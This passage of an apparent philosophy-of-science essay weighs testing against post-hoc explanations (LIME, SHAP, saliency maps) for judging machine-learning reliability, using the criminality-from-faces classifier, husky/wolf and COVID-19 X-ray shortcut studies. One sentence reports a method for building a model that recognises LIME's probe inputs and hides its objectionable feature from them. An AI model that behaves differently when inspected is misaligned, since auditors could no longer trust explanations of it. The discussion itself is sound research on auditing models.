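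Durán misreads the second figure, an AUC, as meaning that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. As in the study of pneumonia networks, the AUC measures only how well the network ranks one group above the other, whereas accuracy also depends on where users set the cutoff between the two labels. Suppose a network gave every criminal a score of 0.4 and everyone else 0.3, and its users counted only scores above 0.5 as criminal. Its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would label nobody a criminal and classify only 60.7% of these photos correctly. The real network misclassified about 195 of the 1,856 photos, roughly twice as many as it would have at 95% accuracy. The error doesn't weaken Durán's argument, since he thinks even 95% accuracy would not be enough.

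Wu and Zhang warned against reading too much into the figures. They assumed that 0.36% of Chinese men are criminals, and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Most of its alarms would then be false, as with L in the screening program, and a flagged man would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. (On their own photos, these two rates would give an accuracy of 91.4%, which doesn't quite match the one they reported.) They opposed any practical use of the classifiers but still took the results as evidence that faces carry information about criminality, partly because four different methods agreed. That agreement is weak evidence, because all four methods learned from the same photos and could have picked up the same flaw.

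To rule out overfitting, the researchers gave the photos random labels and retrained the classifiers. Average accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. This is good evidence that the original labels were connected with something in the photos, but it doesn't show that the connection had anything to do with crime. Random labels are also unrelated to where a photo came from, so a network that sorted photos purely by source would also have fallen to about chance.

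The source of the photos is a serious worry. The police had supplied or published all the photos of criminals, while Wu and Zhang had gathered the others from the internet, mostly from the websites of organizations such as real estate companies and law firms. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that any consistent difference between the police photos and the internet photos matches the labels perfectly. A tester could tell M from L by the 100 X-rays on which the marker and the disease didn't match, but there are no such cases here, so sorting these photos could not show whether the network had learned about faces or about sources.

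Wu and Zhang tried to remove traces of the source by cropping the photos to the face, evening out the brightness and adding random noise to mask any trace of particular cameras. With the most noise, the network's accuracy dropped from 89.51% to 76.88%. It may have lost camera traces that it had been using, or facial detail, and the test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth resisted the noise better, and were still right on 77% to 79% of photos at the highest noise level. So the shapes of the faces in the two sets probably differed somehow. But noise doesn't remove differences in expression or in which men appear on a law firm's website.

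The only test on newly taken photos used four casual photos of each of ten male students. The classifiers labeled them consistently more than 83% of the time, but the test did not measure whether those labels were correct.

The labels were no better. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose photos the police had published, and the paper's breakdown by type of crime adds up to 771 people. Wu and Zhang later admitted that treating court convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight". Bowyer and colleagues think that no labels could have been right. They imagine photos of one man taken before he thinks of committing a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. A developer who labels only the later photos "criminal" has to believe that planning the crime, committing it, or being convicted changed the man's face, while one who labels them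 all "criminal" has to believe that he was born a criminal and that it shows. What counts as a crime also varies by place. Using marijuana, for example, may be legal in one American state and illegal in another.

### Which indicators condemn the classifier

Durán accepts that the network looks reliable by most technical standards but rejects it mainly on scientific grounds, because its two categories have no connection with psychology, social research on crime, or the law. He concedes too much on the technical side, since his own list of technical indicators includes protocols for collecting data and tests on data from outside the original source, and the network does badly on both.

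The lack of theory is also a weaker objection than it seems. Durán allows that BenevolentAI*, which has no theory either, could be believed once trials supported its proposal. Trials couldn't support the face classifier in this way, because there is no agreed fact about a face to compare its output with. That is a much better reason to reject the classifier than the absence of criminologists from the team.

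Social scrutiny caught the problem after publication, but the critics were persuasive because of what they said about the photos and labels. The debate therefore mostly exposed faults of the other two kinds. If nobody had known where the photos came from, the scientists could have debated for years without finding the main technical fault.

Durán uses Wu and Zhang's classifier to show that transparency can mislead people. He says that their appeal to the AUC relies on the network's inner functions, and that it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. But anyone can calculate an AUC from the scores and labels without inspecting the network, and Durán counts accuracy as an indicator external to the algorithm. The example shows that accuracy alone isn't enough to establish reliability, and it isn't really about transparency.

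As a kind of explanation, Wu and Zhang used a separate method to find the features that best distinguished the two sets of photos. On average, the criminals' upper lips were 19.6% more curved, the angle between lines from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth was 23.4% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together. (The first two percentages follow their table of averages, but their text swaps them.) They treated these measurements as a discovery about criminals' faces, but the measurements describe the photos, and the network may have used something else.

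Some critics thought the classifiers were detecting smiles. A smile widens that angle by pulling the corners of the mouth apart, and people posing for a company website have more reason to smile than people posing for a government ID. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed" in the non-criminal group. This is a weak defense, especially since they admitted they had not controlled for faint expressions.

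The people who made the measurements took them as support, while people who considered how the photos were taken saw them as a warning. If a faithful explanation had shown that the classifier relied on traces of image compression, it would have discredited the classifier immediately. Durán concedes in a footnote that a post-hoc explanation could show that a network ignores everything scientifically relevant. But no explanation of the network could have revealed that the labels were indefensible, because that fault existed before training began.

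### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Ratti and Zuchowski report that in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the example of drugs to defend opaque models in medicine. Medical knowledge often consists of associations between a treatment and an outcome, with little theory and no known mechanism behind them. Doctors manage the risks with methods such as randomized trials, which assign the treatment at random. London suggested that people could judge machine learning models in similar ways.

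This is a good answer to the view that opacity alone rules out a model, since the same standard would rule out many drugs. It also casts doubt on how much theory Durán should ask for. But a classifier's test score is weaker evidence than a drug trial. Random assignment breaks the link between a treatment and whatever else makes patients get better or worse, whereas M's test left the link between the marker and the disease in place. Aspirin also acts on much the same body chemistry in every hospital, while X-ray images vary with the equipment.

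Ratti and Zuchowski more cautiously call London's comparison a generative analogy, which means that it suggests a way of doing research without predicting that models will behave like drugs. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who gave biologists a new way to study the relation between DNA and proteins by treating it as a code-breaking problem. Such analogies can also fail, as Lord Kelvin's did when he treated atoms as vortices.

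They borrow from medicine London and Jonathan Kimmelman's idea of what drug developers produce. A molecule becomes a treatment only together with information about the dose, the timing, the patients it suits and the results to expect. London and Kimmelman call this body of information an intervention ensemble. Trials explore its limits, and a doctor then judges whether her patient falls within them.

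### Learning ensembles

Ratti and Zuchowski propose a counterpart for models called the learning ensemble, a set of documented conditions under which people have reason to believe that a model is reliable. They base its three dimensions on existing guidelines for reporting medical trials and prediction models that involve AI.

| Dimension | What developers document | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
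| Boundaries of reliability | The intended users, the equipment, and the source and quality of the data | Training images that all come from one type of scanner |
| Performance | The measures of success, the reasons for choosing them, and results for subgroups | A good average that hides poor results for some patients |
| Function | What the output is for, and how that fits with knowledge of the field | A correct prediction that answers the wrong question |

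Documentation can give a positive reason to expect correct outputs from a model, as when developers show that they used data from many hospitals, or it can show that they avoided a known kind of failure. According to Ratti and Zuchowski, explanation tools can do only the second. For example, these tools can show that a model took a shortcut by using parts of an image unrelated to the disease.

A 2020 cancer study shows how much people can learn from the data alone. Poore and colleagues reported that a model could recognize 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tissue samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. To find the microbes, they took the 7.2% of DNA fragments that didn't seem to match the human genome and looked them up in a database of microbes. But tumors mutate heavily, so human DNA from a tumor may fail to match the standard genome. The databases also contain many human sequences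 mislabeled as microbial. In 2023, Gihawi and colleagues showed that these errors had invalidated the result. Some of the supposed cancer microbes were species known only from extreme environments where no human lives. A biologist could have become suspicious after reading the list of microbes, without knowing anything about the model.

The functional dimension separates what a tool does from what people use it for. An electric screwdriver turns screws, and someone may use it to hang a painting. Caruana and colleagues described a model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. The ranking was statistically accurate because hospitals treated these patients aggressively and many survived. But it was useless for deciding who needed treatment most, since that requires knowing the risk before any treatment. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that a record of what the data represented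 was missing, and they reject Caruana's remedy of using a simpler, more explainable model.

Documentation of this kind helps people judge both ensemble-reliability, which concerns the original context, and use-reliability, which concerns a new one. Suppose the clinic without markers reads in M's documentation that all the training images came from one hospital whose scanners differ from its own, and decides not to rely on M. This protects its patients even though nobody has noticed the marker. But if L was trained on the same images, its documentation would be the same, and the clinic would have to reject L too. The documentation shows which conditions the evidence covers, but to find out which model still works outside them, the clinic has to test both on its own patients.

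### Indicators without agreed weights

Durán lists several problems with computational reliabilism and refers readers to a chapter by the philosopher Ramón Alvarado in the same volume for discussion of such problems. Indicators can conflict, and nobody has settled how much each should count. Durán and Formanek had already ranked expert knowledge as a rather weak source because experts can be idiosyncratic. They ranked verification and validation higher because it rests on mathematics, but they offered no way to measure the difference. They also accepted that the ranking can change. In climate science, for example, data for validation are scarce, so expertise has to count for more.

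Durán replies that the weight given to each indicator depends on the context, people's goals and the habits of each research community. Indicators are provisional, and communities revise them as they learn. He thinks fallible people can't expect much more. This is fair up to a point, since doctors combine blood tests, scans and a patient's own account without a formula, and few people think this makes diagnosis impossible.

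His scheme works well enough for rejecting a bad algorithm. He calls both good technical performance and sound scientific practice necessary, so an algorithm that fails badly on either should be rejected, however well it does on the other. The scheme is less useful to a committee choosing between a classifier with a larger test set and one that more outside radiologists have examined. Because the scheme doesn't weight the indicators, each seller can stress those on which its product does best. The committee can guard against this by deciding how much each indicator counts before it sees any results, but it will have to defend those weights itself.

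### Fields without settled standards

Grote and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a history of successful use and expert approval are good evidence only if the field already has sound standards for what counts as success and who counts as an expert. Machine learning models often unsettle the standards of the fields that adopt them. For example, judges and legal scholars disagree about how far a court should rely on an algorithm's estimate that a defendant will offend again. In such a field, computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide, a way of telling how much a model's outputs are worth. Grote and colleagues add that deep learning lacks a settled theory, which makes it hard to get the formal guarantees that verification was meant to supply.

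Durán's account of social scrutiny suggests in reply that communities can begin without finished standards, because they can work them out through debate and testing. The researchers who argued about baricitinib had no rule for how much to trust BenevolentAI, but they still reached a sensible view of which patients the drug would suit.

They could do so because the drug's effects on patients didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the algorithm. The reply works in fields that have such an independent check. A hospital that is unsure whether to trust a pneumonia classifier can follow its patients and see who turns out to have the disease. Courts have a weaker check. They can count new arrests, but arrests also depend on where the police look, and a jailed defendant can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. For "criminal" faces, there is nothing to check. So the objection limits computational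 reliabilism to fields where people can discover their mistakes, but doesn't refute it.

### Who has to have the reasons

Durán calls his view externalist, like Goldman's. But Durán and Formanek think that Goldman's version, which requires no evidence of reliability from the believer, can't explain why scientists put so much effort into verifying and validating their methods. They therefore add a second step. A researcher can know something by relying on a reliable simulation without first justifying the simulation, but if she claims that a verification procedure is reliable, she has to give reasons. Those reasons will rest on further methods, which must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek say they can't tell where this chain ends.

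It isn't clear how the second step affects a belief formed in the first. If the doctor who found L on an unlabeled memory stick needs reasons for thinking L reliable before she can be justified in believing its outputs, then computational reliabilism is a form of internalism in the older sense. If she needs them only when she claims that L is reliable, the view remains externalist. But it then implies the same verdict about her as Goldman's view does, and it is open to the same objection as in the case of Norman the clairvoyant.

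Durán and Jongsma lean toward the first reading when they describe the strategy as offering reasons to trust an algorithm. The formal definition fits the second reading because it mentions only the algorithm's reliability.

Durán's remarks on teamwork suggest a middle position. He says that nobody builds an algorithm alone and that developers use methods other people have tested. The reasons for trusting a model could be shared in the same way, so that someone in the community must have them but the individual user need not. On this view, the doctor with the memory stick isn't justified in believing L until someone competent has tested it. A colleague who uses L after the hospital has approved it is justified, even if she has never read the test report.

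## What an explanation adds to the evidence from testing

L and M have identical test scores, so a hospital that approved L because of its test report would have had to approve M as well. But anyone who knew that M uses the marker and L uses the lungs could have predicted that M would fail at a hospital that uses markers differently. This is the main reason to think that an explanation can add something to a test score. Explanations can be wrong about a model, but this argument assumes for now that these two are right.

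### From a feature to a prediction

The prediction about M rests on a short argument:

1. M's answers depend on the marker.
2. At the second hospital, the marker doesn't go with pneumonia.
3. So M's score at the first hospital won't carry over to the second.

An explanation of M supports only the claim that its answers depend on the marker. The marker's correlations at the second hospital depend on the scanners and staff there, and somebody has to find them out by asking or looking. If the second hospital used markers as the first does, M would do well there, and the explanation would be the same.

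The explanation still adds a lot, because it implies that M's accuracy at any hospital equals q, the share of that hospital's images on which the marker and the disease go together. No test score covers that many hospitals. But nobody can use the explanation to calculate M's accuracy at a hospital without knowing q there.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the term misleading. People easily overlook the difference because they often already know the relevant facts about the world. Lipton (ACM Queue, 2018) imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them might call every orange object a basketball and still be very accurate on held-out pictures. Anyone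 who hears this knows that oranges are orange too, so the explanation seems to expose the fault by itself. A fault is harder to recognize for a doctor who hears that a classifier relies on the brightness of the image near the diaphragm, because she may not know how that brightness varies between hospitals.

### Choosing between classifiers when scores mislead

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) recreated the choice between M and L in software. They added ten meaningless features to a collection of product reviews. In the data for training and comparing classifiers, each feature appeared in 10% of one class of reviews and 20% of the other, so it helped slightly to tell them apart. In the final test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes. They then trained classifiers until they had pairs that scored within 0.1% of each other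 on the comparison data but differed by at least 5% on the final test.

In one experiment, a program simulated a user choosing between two classifiers. It processed explanations of a few predictions, counted as untrustworthy any prediction that depended on a meaningless feature found in those explanations, and picked the classifier with fewer untrustworthy predictions. It picked the better classifier more often when the explanations came from LIME than when they came from a simpler method. But the researchers had programmed it to recognize the meaningless features, so the explanations only had to show which classifier used features that would stop working.

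They also tried this with people. One classifier learned to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, but its training data was full of clues, such as authors' names, that would not help with other texts. The researchers removed many of these clues before training a second classifier. They then tested both on 819 new web pages about each topic.

| Classifier | Right on held-out posts | Right on new web pages |
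|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who relied on results from the held-out posts would have chosen the wrong classifier. The researchers recruited people online who knew a little about religion but weren't experts in machine learning, and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. The recruits were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages, which they had never seen. But they couldn't have learned from the explanations that it would be right only 69% of the time. That figure came from a test, and a buyer who saw it might reject both classifiers.

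### Huskies and wolves

In the paper's best-known experiment, a classifier labels photos as huskies or wolves. Grote and colleagues cite it as a case where a model turned out to rely on snow, but they don't mention that the classifier was deliberately bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on only 20 photos, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

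The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photos with explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that led to the prediction.

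| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust is hard to interpret because the students weren't also shown a good classifier for comparison. If explanations made them warier of every classifier, trust in this one would have fallen too. The rise from 12 to 25 in the number of students who mentioned snow is more impressive, since general wariness wouldn't make anyone think of snow in particular. But no group answered twice without explanations, and some students may just have needed a second look at the two mistakes, both of which fit the pattern.

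If reliability is a tendency to give correct outputs, the classifier is unreliable because huskies often stand in snow and wolves often don't. The students already knew this about huskies and wolves. Grote and colleagues say that the classifier is unreliable because it relies on the wrong features, which is not quite a full explanation.

### X-ray models for COVID-19

The networks that researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had faults that nobody had planted. Many developers had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another, much as Wu and Zhang did with faces. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what the networks would learn. One of their datasets combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific publications and websites,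 with 112,120 images from the NIH. The other used two collections from the same region of Spain, which the researchers expected to contain fewer misleading differences.

DeGrave and colleagues began with an ordinary outside test. They found that the networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from their own sources, but only 0.76 or 0.70, depending on the direction, when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks had lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models had the same problem, as did the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

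Testing showed that the detectors did badly elsewhere, but not why. To find out, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to an output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained other networks to make images without COVID-19 look like images with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, and the detectors reliably misclassified the altered images.

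Finally, they swapped the side markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without the disease, but lowered it only from nearly 100% to about 99% for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. The network clearly could rely heavily on a marker, but one pair of images can't show how often it did.

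A hospital could have rejected the networks because of their poor results on the outside test alone. The explanations were more useful for judging the performance that the networks kept on that test. They suggested that the networks used the patient's position in the picture, which differed between ill and healthy patients in a similar way in both datasets. A network could therefore use this shortcut and still do fairly well on the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but their measurements don't fully support this. For example, they showed that a network can recognize a patient's sex in both datasets, but not how much their COVID-19 detectors used it.

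They also conclude that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The study better supports a weaker claim, that outside tests can miss some shortcuts and explanations can help find them. Some of these shortcuts could be found without explaining any network, because the differences in markers and borders were plain when the researchers averaged all the images from each source. The remedy also depended more on data than on explanation. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* that changing the design of the networks made little difference, while better data made a lot. He and DeGrave recommend that each hospital in a study contribute images both with and without COVID-19.

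Haynes later combined the same two kinds of evidence on COVID-19 X-ray models, by testing them on other datasets and by covering parts of images to see how much the output depended on them (an occlusion test). Networks trained first on everyday photos and then on a small COVID-19 dataset tended to learn shortcuts. Networks trained first on other chest X-rays lost significantly less performance on new datasets and depended less on areas outside the lungs. Either result could mislead on its own, so their agreement is reassuring.

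### Duede on instruments and experts

Some philosophers see the lack of explanations as a more basic problem. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that none of the usual reasons scientists have for thinking something reliable works for deep networks. He starts with track records. Deep learning as a whole has no useful record, because nobody knows how many attempts have failed. A single network's test results aren't enough either, since networks with equal scores can behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied, and together so common, that even a large test set will leave out many kinds.

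Scientists have trusted many instruments they didn't understand. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids long before anyone knew about pH. Duede thinks such trust can be justified because a physical process connects the instrument to what it measures. Computer simulations lack this kind of connection, but scientists know which mathematical principles a simulation applies and when those principles hold. They can write down every calculation a deep network performs and still not know what principles the network follows, if any.

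Duede then compares networks to experts. A physicist can accept a theorem from a reputable mathematician without following the proof, but only because reviewers have checked it. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can check them. Duede doesn't think post-hoc explanations solve this problem. They estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, whereas scientists don't evaluate a colleague's argument by estimating how she would have answered a slightly different question. Users also have to infer from these estimates what the network responds to.

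Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks. He thinks the justification is of a new kind, and that explanation methods are a promising part of it because they apply observation and experiment to the networks themselves. Grote and colleagues object that he doesn't say what this justification would involve beyond developing better interpretability tools. They also mention a debate over whether human reasoning is any less opaque than a network's.

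M is a further problem for the argument because it isn't opaque to us, as we know its whole rule, yet it is still a bad instrument. A thermometer works in every ward because heat makes mercury expand. Pneumonia doesn't put a marker on an X-ray, so M lacks a stable connection between the feature it uses and the disease, and understanding its rule can't give it one. L may well have such a connection even if nobody can write down its rule, since pneumonia does change how lungs look on an X-ray. Duede says that no direct causal connection with the world mediates a network's output, which seems too strong for a network that detects the effects of a disease in an image.

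His case against test results is strongest when a network moves to a new setting. If a hospital tests a network on a random sample of the patients it will treat, it doesn't matter that training could have produced a different network with the same score, because the hospital has tested the one it will use. Unusual cases remain a problem, as they would for a fully transparent model.

### When testing is enough

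In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan is much less worried about opacity. According to Grote and colleagues, she thinks people can justify using a model without seeing inside it, though transparency matters for scientific discovery and public trust. It matters for trust, in her view, because people often believe they must know a model's inner logic to judge whether it is reliable. That may be a good reason for a hospital to publish explanations, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct.

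Computational reliabilism leads to a similar position. According to Grote and colleagues, it suggests that explanations might at best serve as "an additional plausibility check", provided the model has been validated on data representative of the setting where it will be used and other safeguards are in place.

Where the condition holds, the view seems right. At the second hospital, M is right about 50% of the time and L about 90%. Testing both on a random sample of 50 local images with correct diagnoses measures each classifier's accuracy with a margin of error of about 19 points, which is just small enough to tell them apart. This testing is probably less work than explaining either classifier and checking the explanation.

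But the condition often doesn't hold. In a screening program where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the hospital would need about 5,000 images to find 50 ill patients. A hospital may have to choose a classifier before it has any diagnoses to compare with the outputs. Or it may want to know what will happen when it replaces its scanners next year, when it can't yet sample next year's patients. Then an explanation, together with some knowledge of scanners, may be the best evidence available, and calling it a "plausibility check" understates its value. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may make it harder to ensure that the models generalize or harder for doctors who use them to make good decisions.

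### Guides, defeaters and positive support

The standard an explanation has to meet depends on its use, and it is lowest when the explanation only guides testing. Suppose a saliency map for M highlights the corner of the image. The first hospital can then sort its test images by marker and diagnosis, or erase the markers and run M again. If the map was wrong, the hospital has lost only the time it spent on these tests.

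Such guidance is valuable because testers can't check everything. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each image give over a million combinations, far more than the hospital has images. An explanation can direct testers to one fact worth checking, even one nobody had recorded. If a radiographer already suspects the marker, testers don't need the explanation to guide them to it.

Explanations can also guide repairs. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without expertise in machine learning to look at explanations from the original religion classifier and mark words it should not use. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes per chain of participants, the retrained classifiers did much better on the new web pages. The researchers still needed those pages, which the participants didn't know existed, to find out whether the repairs had worked.

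An explanation can also be a defeater, meaning new information that removes the justification for a belief. A doctor at the second hospital might trust M because it got 900 out of 1,000 right. Once she learns that it uses the marker, and that her own scanners put markers on ill and healthy patients alike, she has no reason to expect that score to hold for her patients. She hasn't learned that M is wrong about any particular patient, and doctors at the first hospital can still expect 90%. To be a defeater, the explanation has to be correct, but it only needs to identify one bad feature on which M depends heavily.

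A local test can make this kind of warning redundant, at least for now. Suppose a third hospital tests M on 1,000 of its own patients and M gets 900 right, because the staff there choose scanners the way the first hospital's staff do. Learning about the marker gives the third hospital no reason to doubt the 90%, but it does show that M should be tested again whenever the staff change how they choose scanners, which the hospital could not have learned from the score.

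An explanation must show much more when people use it to argue that a model will work in a new place. It must show that the model uses a good feature, that nothing bad also has a large influence, and that the model uses the good feature well. A map of the regions that matter to the model doesn't establish the last point, even if it highlights the lungs. If someone reversed all of L's answers, the map would still highlight the lungs, but the reversed classifier would be right only 10% of the time.

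*COVID-Net*, a paper on another network for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays, uses an explanation in this ambitious way. It reports applying an explanation method to several images and finding that the network mainly used areas in the lungs, and it concludes that the network was not relying on things like embedded markings. DeGrave and colleagues had designed their first dataset to resemble the data behind popular models such as COVID-Net, and networks trained on it did rely on such markings. COVID-Net itself may not have relied on them, since different networks can learn different things from similar data. But reassuring explanations of a few images are weak evidence against a fault that the data made so likely, and a test at another hospital would have been much stronger.

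An explanation can seem reassuring even when the model is wrong. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a network labeled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME showed that it had used the fretboard. They say this enhances trust in the network because the mistake was reasonable. It was, but the explanation doesn't show how often the network makes that mistake, which someone using it to sort guitars should still want to know. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) describes interpretability as providing an argument for or against trusting a model, which brings "clarity, not a guarantee".

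The positive support an explanation gives is most useful where nobody can test the model yet, and it loses most of its value once there are plenty of results from where the model is used. Unfortunately, the hospitals that most need this support also have the fewest results to check it against.

### Shortcuts and discoveries

Snow is clearly irrelevant to whether an animal is a husky or a wolf, but explanations of real models often point to features whose relevance is less obvious. DeGrave and colleagues regarded the diaphragm and the outline of the heart as probable shortcuts, partly because radiologists don't routinely look there for signs of COVID-19. On its own, this is weak evidence, since a network might have found a real sign that radiologists had missed. Litmus, for example, is a good test for acids even though color seems to have nothing to do with sourness.

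DeGrave and colleagues had better evidence about the patients' position. Shoulders tended to appear higher in the images from the COVID-19 source, and when the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners of a healthy patient's image, the network's estimate of how likely she was to have COVID-19 went up. They could also explain the difference in shoulder height, because the two sources had positioned their patients differently.

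One way to investigate an unfamiliar feature is to check whether it still predicts the disease among patients whose images come from the same scanner and the same staff. M's marker would fail this check because every image from the scanner that prints it has one, so it can't separate the ill from the healthy among those patients. A cloudy patch in the lung could still predict the disease among them.

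Once an explanation has suggested the feature, researchers can do this without the model. Grote and colleagues give roughly this answer to Krishnan's claim that scientific discovery requires transparency. In their view, it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis is really linked to the model, as long as further research shows that the hypothesis is fruitful. Even a mistaken explanation could lead to a discovery.

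A feature can pass the check and still be the wrong one to use. For example, chest tubes are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on seeing them may miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

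## Testing whether the explanation itself can be relied on

Anyone who knows that M uses the marker can predict where M will fail. But a hospital would have to learn this from an explanation tool, and such tools make mistakes. It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning correct about the model, because people mostly use the tools on models they don't already understand.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* points out that a match between a heat map and a radiologist's outline of the diseased area supports the explanation only on the assumption that the model tracks the disease. M does not track the disease, so a perfect match would prove that its heat map was wrong.

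### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. For an X-ray, it proceeds in five steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, graying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
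5. Find the weighted sum of a few patches that best fits the recorded outputs.

The last step chooses the numbers w₁, w₂ and so on that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ − …)²

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, π(z) is the copy's weight, and z₁ is 1 if patch 1 is visible and 0 if it is gray. The numbers w₁, w₂ and so on are the explanation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a large image network. They limited each explanation to ten patches, and each explanation took about ten minutes.

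LIME correctly identifies what M depends on when an image contains the marker. M outputs 1 ("pneumonia") whenever the marker's patch is visible and 0 whenever it is gray, so that patch gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0. On an image without the marker, M outputs 0 for every copy, because graying out patches can't add a marker. All the weights are then 0, so the explanation doesn't show that M depends on the marker.

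LIME's explanations can also misrepresent the model. LIME makes its copies of the image at random, so a second run may give different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. Patches may also be the wrong units, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", which no list of patches can explain. And if the model's behavior isn't close to a weighted sum even near the original image, no choice of weights will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits the copies and showing users the result.

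A good fit on the altered copies still doesn't guarantee a good fit on real X-rays, which don't contain gray patches. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this difference by training a model to recognize LIME's altered inputs and use acceptable features on those, while using an objectionable feature on all other inputs.

### How Shapley values produce an explanation

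Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among the members of a team. It adds the features of an input one at a time, notes how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every order in which the features could arrive. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

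φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S and f(S) is the output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With twenty features, there are over half a million such sets for each feature, so tools usually estimate the values from a sample.

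An image might contain both a marker and a cloudy patch in the lung. One simple model outputs 1 if either feature is present, another outputs 1 only if both are, and both models output 0 if neither is. When the features are added one at a time, the output rises from 0 to 1 with the first feature in the "either" model and with the second in the "both" model. Each feature comes first in half the possible orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both models. The Shapley values therefore don't show that erasing the marker would change the output of only the "both" model.

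A further difficulty is that a model can't run on an image with a feature missing. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the output to expect given the features in S. Suppose that at the first hospital all ill patients and no healthy ones have cloudy lungs, and take an ill patient with the marker. M's average output there is 0.5. Knowing only that her lungs are cloudy raises the expected output to 0.9, because 90% of ill patients have the marker. The values are then

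marker: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3

lungs: ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2

The lungs get two fifths of the credit although M ignores them. Lundberg and Lee also offer a simplification that treats features as independent. It would give the marker 0.5 and the lungs 0, which correctly describes M. But it combines markers and lungs that may rarely occur together, and other models may behave oddly on such combinations.

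### Tests with a known answer

Testers who don't know how a model works can instead build one whose workings they know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. They planted a shortcut in one class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed the network as using the shortcut if more than 85% of these images moved to the class where it had been planted, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved, whichever shortcut and class they tested.

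They then made heat maps with four methods based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. A similarity score compared the maps, with 1 for identical pictures. The researchers treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal map highlights only the tag. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Method | Network using the tag, compared with the ideal map | Normal network, compared with the same map | The two networks' maps of untagged images, compared with each other |
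|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
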